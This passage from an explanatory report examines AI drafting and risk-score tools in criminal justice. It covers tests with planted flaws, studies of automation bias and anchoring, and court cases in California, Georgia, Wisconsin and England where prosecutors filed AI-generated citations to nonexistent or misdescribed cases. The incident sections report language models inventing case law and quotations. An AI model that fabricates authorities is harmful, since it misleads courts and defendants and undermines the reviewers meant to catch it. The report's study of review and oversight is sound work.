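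Some of the planted flaws should be easy to miss. A missing reason for a search, for example, is much harder to notice than a sentence stating that the search was illegal. The office could also use real cases that its prosecutors dropped, since planted flaws may stand out more than natural ones.

The office should run each file through the model several times, but adding files is more useful than adding runs. It should test with the same prompt and settings that its staff use, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

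Several prosecutors should also decide the files without the tool, which would provide the human comparison that Pulvino and colleagues lacked. If prosecutors miss 20% of the flaws and the tool misses 10%, the tool could be a useful second check, as long as prosecutors keep looking for flaws themselves.

Pulvino and colleagues suggest testing prompts that tell the model to flag legal problems or to withhold an answer when it is uncertain. Paired files, one with a lawful search and one with an unlawful search, would show whether such a prompt works. If the model finds a serious problem with both searches, the prompt has only made it flag searches by default.

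## Automation bias and anchoring in the people who review

Paired files can show how often a model is wrong. The prosecutor who reads the output also affects how many of those errors reach a suspect. Psychologists have studied two ways a machine's answer can mislead the person checking it.

Automation bias includes both accepting an output because a machine produced it and no longer looking for evidence against it. Suppose a tool's summary says that Mara Lind, the suspect in the invented shop theft case, "made no attempt to pay", but the till log contradicts this. A prosecutor might read the log and still approve the summary, or never open the log because the summary seems complete. The second error is probably more common in a busy office and harder to detect, because the prosecutor never sees the conflicting evidence.

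Anchoring occurs when the first number or proposal a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. It can happen without a machine, and to people who don't trust one. A prosecutor who thinks a tool's proposed sentence of ten months is too high may settle on eight, when she would have chosen six if she had started from the file. Although she rejected the proposal, it still raised her sentence by two months. Legal training doesn't seem to prevent this. Thomson Reuters describes a study by researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt universities that found anchoring among 167 American federal magistrate judges. Anchoring probably also affected the Shanghai prosecutors who found it hard to depart from a recommended sentence.

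Relying on a tool is not in itself a bias. If software reads dates correctly 999 times in 1,000, a prosecutor who accepts nearly all of them is behaving sensibly. She is using judgement if her acceptance depends on the output being right, for example if she accepts 98% of correct outputs but only 30% of wrong ones. If she accepts 98% of both, she is not using judgement, because she is as likely to accept an error as a correct answer.

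A high rate of agreement is therefore hard to interpret. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a risk score for prisoners, only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi rates as high risk reoffend. The officials may well be deferring too much to the score, but the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings. If most prisoners get a low rating and most of those don't reoffend, officials could agree with nearly every rating and usually be right.

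### What gets past a reviewer

The number of errors left after review is a simple sum:

errors after review = (model errors × share that reviewers miss) + correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override

Suppose a model drafts one key finding in each of 1,000 files and gets 100 wrong, while prosecutors working without it would get 80 wrong. These figures are invented.

| How prosecutors review | Model errors they miss | Correct findings they wrongly change | Errors left |
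|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 58 |
| In a hurry | 80 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 89 |
| By confirming everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| With strong distrust of the tool | 20 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 110 |
| Without the tool | | | 80 |

Careful reviewers do better than the model or the prosecutors would alone. Hurried reviewers do worse than they would have without the tool, even though they correct 20 of its errors. An office that counted only those corrections would conclude that its review was working. Distrustful reviewers catch the most model errors but have the worst total because they also change 90 correct findings.

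With a better model, review can add more errors than it removes. If the model made only 20 errors in 1,000 files, careful reviewers with the same rates would miss 8 of them and wrongly change about 20 correct findings, leaving about 28 errors. That is far fewer than 80, but more than the 20 that would remain without review. Offices have other reasons to keep a prosecutor, who can answer questions about the decision in court. But as models improve, an office needs to examine what its reviewers change as closely as what they miss.

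The sum counts an error as caught only if the reviewer replaces it with the right answer. It also treats all errors as equally easy to catch, but some are harder than others. For files like the severely flawed police reports that Pulvino and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5, how often the office's prosecutors miss an unlawful search matters more than the office's overall miss rate.

### Judging before or after seeing a wrong answer

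Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments on the order in which people see the evidence, give their own judgement and see an AI system's output. In the first, 150 Spanish adults, few of whom had any background in justice, each judged three invented cases online: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case they read seven witness statements, either all pointing towards guilt or all pointing towards innocence. They then saw a rating of the probability of guilt as high or low, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had made up these ratings, which were right in the first two cases and wrong in the last.

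About half of the participants saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. These are the results for the case with the wrong rating:

| | Saw the rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Answer was correct when confirming or changing the rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

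People who judged before seeing the wrong rating were much more accurate at first. Their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2% once they saw it, which removed most of their advantage over the other group. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating, 15 who saw it before judging and 10 who judged first. The only possible answers were high, medium and low, so the 67 others who answered wrongly must have chosen "medium". Some would have chosen it anyway, but the fall in accuracy suggests that many were compromising between the evidence and the machine's rating. That looks more like anchoring than automation bias. An office's records would count all 67 as overrides.

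The ratings also helped when they were right. Of the people who saw the ratings before judging, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. If the judgements in the two cases were independent, that is an accuracy of about 79% and 59% per case. At those rates, people who first saw the output of a tool that was right 90% of the time would make about 75% of their judgements correctly, compared with 60% for people who had not seen it. Seeing the answer first would then improve accuracy overall, but make it much worse in the cases where the tool was wrong.

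The second experiment didn't confirm that benefit. In it, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings were wrong in three of the cases. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing a rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had already seen a wrong rating put it at 28. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Correct ratings made no significant difference, perhaps because the researchers had removed the ambiguous statements, which left little room for improvement. A shift of about ten points in cases this easy is worrying, since real files are rarely so clear.

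About 30% of each group got all three answers right when they confirmed or changed the wrong ratings. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the errors again made the people who had judged first less accurate. The first experiment is better evidence for this because its participants chose from the same three options in both steps. In the second, they moved from a 100-point scale to three options, so the results of the two steps aren't directly comparable.

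### A bail judge in Dane County

A field experiment with real defendants found a much smaller influence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases a person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment calculates risk scores from age and nine facts about criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases, so which cases came with one was effectively random. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in a talk with the same title, reported 1,891 cases from mid-2017 to 2019.

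Errors were hard to measure because nobody can observe what a person who had to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The random split partly solves this problem, because both halves should contain about the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gave signature bonds to fewer of these people in one half, the judge must have demanded unnecessary cash bail from more of them in that half.

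Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation had no detectable effect on the judge's error rate for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, largely because more people would have had to post cash bail unnecessarily. A language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse.

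The null result doesn't mean that the judge ignored the recommendations. The study's counts give these rates of cash bail:

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge's agreement with the recommendations rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. Some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, and the two shifts cancelled out in the total. The judge still departed from about a quarter of the recommendations, usually to be more lenient.

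Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, explain why another court might get a different result. Only one judge took part and saw the score in half of the cases. People like to work consistently, so the judge may have kept to a method that worked without the score. Raji and Liu model a judge who follows recommendations more as they become more frequent, and less after many high-risk warnings or visible mistakes. If they are right, a court that showed the score in every case could see a larger effect. Their argument rests on mathematical models and a simulation using the Dane County data, so it gives reason to doubt the null result but does not show that it is wrong.

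### Virginia's judges followed the score less over time

Courts in Virginia have used risk scores at sentencing since the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. A score below a cutoff produces a recommendation for diversion, meaning a sentence other than incarceration. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

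So the recommendation clearly influenced judges. But they diverted fewer than half of the people the score recommended for diversion, and they appeared to use the scores less as the years passed. If experience simply made people more complacent, their use of the scores should have risen. Stevenson and Doleac think judges didn't find the scores useful.

Part of the reason is that the score only predicts reoffending, and the judges had other aims as well. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' risk of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by only 4. Many of these overrides were therefore choices about the purpose of sentencing, and a more accurate score wouldn't have prevented them.

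Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. The published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a more favourable study of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. A recommendation for an alternative sentence raised low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and following the advice reduced the chance of returning to jail. Both studies found that recommendations influenced judges' decisions, but they disagree about whether this did any good.

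### From risk scores to case summaries

These results conflict on how strongly a machine's output affects people. In the first Spanish experiment, one wrong rating cut accuracy by 23 percentage points. In Dane County, agreement rose by less than 6 points. In Virginia, the effect was clear at the cutoff but seemed to fade. Officials in Catalonia hardly ever disagree with their tool. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that little is known about when overriding helps.

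The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Agudo and colleagues planted wrong answers and measured the harm they did. The American studies measured the average effect of scores that were only sometimes helpful. That average can be small even if the tool strongly influences people in the few cases where it is badly wrong. The American judges also had experience, and in Virginia they had an established practice that conflicted with the score.

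It isn't clear how far any of this applies to prosecutors reading text from an LLM. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left summarising and drafting tools out of their review. There are good reasons to expect these tools to have a stronger effect, and some to expect a weaker one.

The main reason to expect a stronger effect with summaries is that the people in these studies could compare the machine's answer with other information. The Spanish participants had read every witness statement before they saw the rating, and the judge in Dane County could have a police affidavit and hear from a defence lawyer. A prosecutor who reads a model's summary of Lind's file may have nothing to compare it with, because they read it instead of the evidence. The Spanish experiments also put all the evidence on the screen, so they couldn't measure whether people stop looking for more, which is the bigger danger with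 summaries.

A prosecutor can check a summary against the file, but a judge can't look up whether a defendant will miss a hearing next month. Prosecutors also have more to lose from a mistake than paid participants in an online study. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, though the people in those studies were using risk scores.

The frequency of errors also matters. The invented AI in Spain was wrong one time in three. Current language models are wrong much less often on many tasks, so relying on them is more often justified. But a prosecutor who has just confirmed 200 good summaries will probably read the next one less carefully, and might not notice if it leaves out the till log.

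### Trials with prosecutors and judges

Two trials with prosecutors could reduce this uncertainty, but neither had posted results when its registry entry was last checked. Ramos Maqueda (2025), in *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*, registered an experiment with the Czech public prosecutor's office in January 2025. It planned to invite all 1,250 active prosecutors and 80 trainees to recommend sentences in two hypothetical theft cases. One group would get no risk score, a second would get a score and be told that only prosecutors can see it, and a third would get the same score and be told that it is also in the court file. Comparing the two groups with scores would show whether prosecutors follow a score more closely when a judge could ask why they hadn't. The registry listed no results in April 2026, although they may have appeared elsewhere.

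The Czech trial expected only 200 to 250 responses. With about 83 prosecutors in each group, it could reliably detect only a large effect on one case, roughly 22 percentage points if half of the prosecutors would otherwise recommend prison. It also can't measure automation bias directly, because the defendants are hypothetical and there is no real outcome to show whether the score was wrong.

The Brazilian trial uses a tool closer to those that prosecutors now use. *AI-Integrated Tools for Improved Civil Prosecution Outcomes in Trafficking Cases* (Babiarz, Miller and Seiler, 2026) is testing Bússola I.A., a system for federal labour prosecutors who pursue labour trafficking. Language models extract details from incoming tips, summarise them, describe photographs and witness interviews, and fill in first drafts of lawsuits. The researchers randomly assigned the tool to 11 of 23 jurisdictions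 and expect at least 700 cases. The trial runs until the end of 2027, and its registry entry listed no results in June 2026.

The study's main outcome is the total value of civil penalties in each case. That will show whether the tool helps prosecutors win larger penalties, but not whether they catch its mistakes. A prosecutor who accepts an exaggerated summary of a worker's interview might even obtain a larger settlement.

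The largest trial with results is reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. In the second, 180 got the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and in the third, 182 got only the general course. JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieves passages from Pakistani judgments and statutes, with footnotes that link to the source.

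Judges trained on the tool sent about 212 more prompts than judges without access, while those who had only the general course sent about 25 more. A district with the median share of trained judges resolved about 6.3% more cases a year than one with no trained judges. The appeal rate didn't rise, and the measured quality of written judgments didn't fall.

The results on output are encouraging, but Mehmood and colleagues didn't measure how often the model was wrong or how often judges noticed. Appeals are a weak substitute, because a litigant has to notice an error before appealing, and higher courts may take years to decide. In about a fifth of the prompts, judges asked the model to do substantive work, such as assessing which decision was right or writing the reasons without much guidance. They may then have had no view of their own to compare with the answer.

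The training taught judges to check the output against legal sources. It also shifted their use of the models from open-ended legal questions towards improving text and summarising. That should reduce invented law, but not omissions from summaries.

### What might help

The remedy with the most evidence is having people judge before they see the algorithm's output. Agudo and colleagues report their own experiments and describe one by Green and Chen, in which people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Participants were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues on meal choices, some people who chose before seeing wrong AI advice still followed it, but as a group they did better than people who saw the advice first.

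The fall from 66.2% to 43.2% in the first Spanish experiment shows that judging first isn't enough if the same person can then quietly revise the answer. An office should keep the first judgement on record. Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest using the AI only as a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling any disagreement. This would have protected many of the correct first judgements in their experiment, as long as whoever settled the disagreement also read the evidence.

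Prosecutors could write down the main question before opening the summary, which would take less time than reading the whole file first. In Lind's case, writing "did she think she had paid?" would take a few seconds and would give the prosecutor a reason to look for the till log. An office could use the full procedure on a random sample of files.

An office could measure what its reviewers miss by planting known errors in some drafts, counting how many the prosecutors correct, and removing the rest before anyone acts on the drafts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested software this way, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs that contained injected errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors but had an F1 score of only 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so nearly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. The same test with prosecutors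 would show both the errors they miss and the needless changes they make, which are the two parts of the error sum.

If prosecutors missed 20 of 50 planted errors, the office could estimate its miss rate at 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to show a problem across the office, but a handful of planted errors per person would be too few to judge an individual prosecutor. The errors should also resemble real ones, because a test with only invented case names would not measure whether prosecutors notice missing till logs.

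Planted errors might also make people more careful. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, found that law students who had encountered several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had encountered none. But students who check more will find more fabrications, so the survey can't show whether finding them made students check more. An office could find out by planting errors for a random half of its prosecutors and later testing how carefully all of them check.

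The time spent on each file is easier to record. Lind's video lasts about 90 seconds, so a prosecutor who confirms the summary 40 seconds after opening the file can't have watched it all. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been on the phone. Very short times are therefore a good way to choose files for a second look, but requiring a minimum time would mostly lead people to leave files open.

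An office also has to give its reviewers enough time. Before the Pakistani trial, the average judge decided 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. That is about 37 minutes per case, which has to include checking a model's sources.

The override rate is the simplest figure to monitor, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers' changes were correct. In the example with 100 model errors in 1,000 files, the careful reviewers changed 78 findings, of which 60 were wrong and 18 were right. A worse group could also change 78, by correcting 20 wrong findings and wrongly changing 58 right ones. Both groups would have an override rate of 7.8%, but the careful group would leave 58 errors and the other 138. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the prosecutors may have become complacent or the model may have improved.

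To tell these apart, experienced prosecutors would have to decide a random sample of files again from the evidence, without seeing the model's output or the first prosecutor's answer. The sample should include outputs that reviewers accepted as well as those they changed, and be large enough to compare groups of suspects. In the Virginia courts where the risk score had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

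## False citations in prosecutors' court filings

Most experiments on reviewers use invented cases or risk scores. Court filings show how review works in real prosecution offices, because the defence and the judge can look up every case a prosecutor cites. In California, Georgia, Wisconsin and England, judges or the defence have found that prosecutors cited decisions that don't exist or misdescribed real ones.

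Verification means comparing a statement with the source it relies on. For a legal citation, this involves an existence check and a support check. The existence check determines whether the case is real and whether any words quoted from it appear in it. The support check determines whether the case backs up the point it is cited for.

Suppose a prosecutor argues that Mara Lind, the suspect in the invented shop theft case, was dishonest even if she thought she had paid, and cites *Ivey v Genting Casinos*. The case is real. The UK Supreme Court decided it in 2017, and anyone can find it in a free database in about a minute. But under the judgment, courts must start with what the person knew or believed, which helps Lind. The prosecutor would learn this only by finding and understanding the relevant passage, which might take a quarter of an hour.

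An invented case in a filing shows that neither the author nor a supervisor checked that the decision supported the point, since there was no decision to read. Real citations don't show that anyone made this check, because the author may have looked up the case names and read nothing else.

### Nevada County, California

Between August and November 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, a small county in the Sierra Nevada foothills, filed six briefs with false citations in four felony cases. The most detailed account is *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers for one of the defendants. Their account is partisan because they wanted an appeal court to investigate the office. But they attached many of the filings, and the office has admitted to errors in all four cases.

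The first brief opposed a motion to exclude evidence in a drug case against Kalen Turner. It attributed quotations to four cases, but the quotations don't appear in those cases or any others. The judge raised the problem at a hearing on 28 August and warned Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, about AI hallucinations. That day, the office asked to withdraw the brief. Stuart says supervisors immediately warned staff not to rely on AI and told them to check their earlier filings.

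One of those earlier filings was a brief in which another prosecutor, Madison Maxwell, asked the court to refuse mental health diversion (treatment instead of prosecution) to a defendant named McGrath. According to Santina and colleagues, the brief cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions, and only one of them was real and fully accurate. The volume and page number given for "People v. Sarmiento" belonged to a case about a San Diego ballot measure on occupancy taxes. Someone could have looked up all 12 in less than half an hour, at a minute or two each. Nobody in the office reported the errors, despite the instruction to check.

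Maxwell also wrote the brief that made the affair widely known. Kyle Kjoller was in jail awaiting trial on gun charges because he couldn't afford bail, and he asked the Court of Appeal to rule that his detention was unlawful. Maxwell's answer, filed on 4 September, cited eight cases. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* reports that three of them didn't exist and that she misdescribed three real ones. The page numbers she gave for the invented cases belonged to decisions about a butter knife, a scooter company and uninsured drivers. Maxwell had signed what California lawyers call a verification, declaring under penalty of perjury that she had read the brief and knew its contents to be true, but a lawyer can sign one without reading any of the cited cases.

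Kjoller's lawyers reported the errors on 17 September and asked for sanctions (penalties for misconduct in a case). According to Santina and colleagues, Stuart and Maxwell phoned the public defender the next day and said first that the citations were to real lower court decisions, then that they were to civil cases Maxwell had cited by mistake. Maxwell later told a defence lawyer that she had mixed up cases open in several browser tabs. Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief* (2025) reports that the office blamed "scrivener's errors", or copying mistakes, in a further brief. The office insisted in that brief that "the errored citations belong to real cases".

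Mixing up open browser tabs could account for a real case name with the wrong page number. But as Santina and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why a prosecutor working on a bail case would have been reading about a scooter company's contractors.

Kjoller's lawyers say Stuart threatened them with professional discipline for raising the matter. Stuart says she only mentioned the general principle that an unfounded motion for sanctions can itself lead to sanctions. The Court of Appeal twice refused to impose sanctions, without giving reasons.

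On 30 October, the defence pointed out the errors in the McGrath brief. Stuart has declared that she and Maxwell discussed them and decided not to file a correction. On 13 November, Maxwell filed amended briefs in that case and in the case of a defendant named Mosley, where she had used nearly the same text. Four days later, Stuart told the court that the office had corrected the errors.

The amended briefs no longer contained the invented quotations, but they still cited cases for points those cases don't address. In one place, Maxwell had replaced an invented citation with a real case that was irrelevant to her argument. The amended briefs would do much better on an existence check but still fail a support check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a similar correction by a lawyer in a private firm. When he learned that his quotations didn't exist, he removed the quotation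 marks but kept the wrong account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

The dates that Santina and colleagues list give these delays for the four original briefs:

| Case | Who reported the errors | Days from filing to report | Days from report to full correction or request to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | The judge | 20 | 0 |
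| McGrath | The defence | 78 | 67 |
| Kjoller | The defence | 13 | 163 |
| Mosley | The defence | 62 | 64 |

In January 2026, the California Supreme Court unanimously told the Court of Appeal to reconsider, according to Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court steps in on AI-hallucinated prosecutor brief* (2026). The lower court had to order the prosecutor's office to explain why it shouldn't face sanctions. It could also appoint a referee to hear evidence and make findings, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026).

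The Nevada County District Attorney's Office had already changed its account once. In November 2025, it publicly admitted that a prosecutor had used AI in one filing and said it had promptly corrected errors in two others. By February 2026, it was acknowledging serious errors in four cases. The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* quotes the district attorney, Jesse Wilson, as writing that the Kjoller brief had "all the markings" of generative AI errors and that his office "was not fully prepared" for the risks.

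Wilson's office also said it had audited 18 months of briefs and found only minor citation problems, which did not appear to come from AI. Santina and colleagues object that the office hasn't explained who did the audit, how many briefs it covered or what counted as a minor error. Their objection is strong because the office had earlier described the invented cases in the McGrath brief as "citation inaccuracies".

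Maxwell gave her own account in a sworn declaration in August 2026, which Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*. Maxwell claims that Stuart urged prosecutors to use AI although the office had no policy or training on it, and that her supervisor refused to let her report the mistakes immediately and apologise. She joined the office in July 2024, in her first job after law school, and says she didn't know that a language model could insert cases that don't exist. She can't say for certain which errors came from AI, her own drafting or neurological symptoms of diabetes, which was unmanageable at the time. The office didn't immediately respond to CalMatters, which published Johnson's article.

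No court has tested Maxwell's account. She had reasons to share the blame, since she was facing possible sanctions, and she had repeatedly denied using AI. But the office's records support parts of her account. The office adopted its first formal AI policy on 10 November 2025, more than ten weeks after the judge's warning, and Stuart confirms the decision not to file a correction in October. Stuart's statement that she warned staff against AI in August is harder to reconcile with Maxwell's claim, although the office began a trial of an AI research tool on 11 September. Stuart may have discouraged chatbots and encouraged the research tool, or changed her advice.

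Johnson reports that in August 2026 the Court of Appeal appointed a judge to investigate. Civil Rights Corps, the non-profit representing Kjoller, says only that the court announced it intended to appoint a referee (*Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*). No findings seem to have appeared since.

The false citations don't seem to have decided any of the four cases. Kjoller got a new bail hearing after the Court of Appeal signalled that it might rule in his favour, and a court later convicted him of several firearms offences. The office says it withdrew the Turner brief before anyone argued the legal issue. McGrath and Mosley probably lost the most, because the courts postponed their cases for long periods while the lawyers argued about the briefs.

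### Clayton County, Georgia

In Georgia, false citations passed from a prosecutor's brief into a court's order. Hannah Payne asked for a new trial after a court sentenced her to life in prison plus 13 years for crimes that included the murder of Kenneth Herring. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, used AI to draft both a proposed order for the judge and the briefs opposing Payne's request. American judges often ask one side to draft an order, which they can then change or sign.

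On 12 September 2025, the trial court in *Payne v. State* refused a new trial. Its order contained nine citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the point, according to the state Supreme Court's opinion (Land, 2026). Leslie should have checked the citations before she filed anything, and the judge should have checked them before adopting the order. Payne's lawyers could also have checked them, though the opinion doesn't mention whether they did. The Supreme Court seems to have found the errors itself, and it questioned Leslie about them in March 2026.

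At that hearing, Leslie said that someone had revised her draft order and that she didn't believe the false citations had been in her version. When the court asked for a written explanation, she acknowledged using AI for the draft order as well as the briefs without independently verifying the citations. She identified 12 more unsupported citations in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

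Even this correction was incomplete. Leslie listed *Bryant v. State* among cases that didn't support her argument, but the Supreme Court found that it appeared not to exist. The court also found at least one misused case that she hadn't listed. She had every reason to be thorough, since she knew by then that the state's highest court was checking her work, but she still missed errors. An office that asks a lawyer to audit her own filings should expect her to miss some too.

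In May 2026, the Supreme Court admonished Leslie and her office and barred her from practising before it for six months. She must complete 12 extra hours of legal training before she can return. According to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026), the district attorney had already suspended her and filed a complaint with the state bar.

Two justices disagreed with the decision to admonish the district attorney, who had apologised and promised new policies. They argued that she must be able to rely on her staff to work ethically. The majority replied that it had admonished the office, not her personally. The dissenting justices are right that no head of an office can check every brief, but someone still needs to check them, because an honest prosecutor can pass on a false citation without knowing it.

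The main effect on Payne was delay. The Supreme Court cancelled the order without deciding whether she deserved a new trial, and told the trial court to write another without a draft from either side. Almost eight months after the first order, she was still in prison and waiting for a valid ruling on her request.

### Kenosha County, Wisconsin

FOX6 News' *Kenosha County DA sanctioned; AI use called into question* (2026) reports that Kenosha County District Attorney Xavier Solis himself filed a response in January 2026 to a request to dismiss charges against two men over a 2023 break-in at a trucking company. Defence lawyers soon told the court that the response contained AI hallucinations. On 6 February, Judge David Hughes struck the response, so the court would disregard it. He did so because it contained false citations and because Solis had broken a local policy by not disclosing that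 he had used AI.

Hughes dismissed the charges at the same hearing, and some reports attributed this to the AI errors, including Hoodline in its headline *Kenosha Judge Smacks DA After Bogus AI Citations Blow Break-In Cases* (2026).

Hughes dismissed the cases on a separate legal ground, finding that the evidence at a preliminary hearing about two years earlier, before Solis took office, hadn't established probable cause, so the cases shouldn't have gone forward for trial. Michael Cicchini, one of the defence lawyers, explains this in CBS 58's *Judge sanctions Kenosha district attorney for AI in court, case dismissed*, and Solis also says that the judge relied on the records of the preliminary hearing. Their agreement is good evidence, because Cicchini had no reason to protect Solis. Striking the response removed the prosecution's written argument, which may have helped the defence a little,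 but neither lawyer suggests that it decided the matter.

The court record describes the citations as "hallucinated and false". John Gross, a law professor who looked at the documents for CBS 58, said the AI had cited real Wisconsin cases but misdescribed them. If Gross is right about all of them, Solis would have had to read the cases to find the errors, because checking that they existed would not have been enough. His mistake is therefore less revealing than Maxwell's, though he was still responsible for it.

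The defence found the errors within about five weeks, and the false citations apparently did the two men no harm. They had already waited nearly three years with charges pending on evidence that the judge found insufficient. Because Hughes dismissed the charges without prejudice, prosecutors can file them again.

### A charging decision in England

In England, the written reasons for prosecuting a child contained a false citation. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes the High Court's judgment. Police arrested the boy in April 2024 over an alleged offence when he was 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to charge him in October 2025, and his solicitors later asked it to reconsider.

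On 21 April 2026, a Senior Crown Prosecutor decided to continue a case involving a boy. Her written record referred three times to *R v J*, a Court of Appeal judgment that doesn't exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered that the judgment didn't exist after the Crown Prosecution Service sent them the record on 7 October. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't changed the outcome of the case.

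Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understands the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the CPS's safeguards for its approved drafting tool wouldn't have helped. A prosecutor who reads the answer at the top of a search page may not think of that as using a language model. Looking up the case before relying on it would have exposed the error wherever it came from.

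The Chief Crown Prosecutor's confirmation is more troubling, because it was a second human review by a very senior lawyer and still missed a false case that a search of a law database would have exposed. Perhaps the Chief Crown Prosecutor concentrated on whether prosecution was right in principle and assumed that the citations were sound. That would be a natural way to divide the work, but it leaves the person who made the mistake responsible for checking the citations.

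The CPS also had a warning before October. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported in July that CPS lawyers had cited two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court. If the CPS rechecked other recent work after that, it apparently missed the April record.

### Why the visible errors are a poor guide to the rest

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court filings that contain AI falsehoods. According to The Sacramento Bee, it had more than 800 American cases by spring 2026. That is a small number beside the work of the courts. California's alone concluded about 439,000 criminal cases in the year to mid-2024. But the database can only include errors that somebody noticed, so it depends on two things:

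errors discovered = errors made × chance of discovery

The chance of discovery probably varies a great deal between types of error. These figures for one office are invented:

| Type of error | Errors made | Chance of discovery | Errors discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Wrong summary of the evidence | 150 | 2% | 3 |
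| Total | 230 | | 19 |

Invented cases make up less than a tenth of the errors but more than half of the 19 discoveries, so someone who looked only at the discoveries would conclude that they were the main problem. If every type of error instead had a 50% chance of discovery, the same 19 discoveries would mean that the office had made only 38 errors. No one can tell from the discoveries alone which scenario is closer to the truth.

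An invented case is easy to discover because a search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the case doesn't exist. Discovering that a real case has been misdescribed requires reading it, and discovering an error in a summary of evidence requires having the evidence, which the defence may not have at the charging stage.

In a letter that Santina and colleagues attached to their brief, the California Public Defenders Association argues that misdescribed cases can easily go unnoticed in busy criminal courts. Defence lawyers don't have time to check every citation by hand, and judges often read the papers shortly before a hearing and rule from the bench. Some lawyers may also hesitate to accuse prosecutors they will face again. About 98% of California's criminal cases end before trial, so few get the scrutiny of a trial or appeal. The association represents defence lawyers and was arguing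 for sanctions, but its description of the workload is plausible, given that Nevada County's public defender has eight lawyers and about half the prosecutors' budget.

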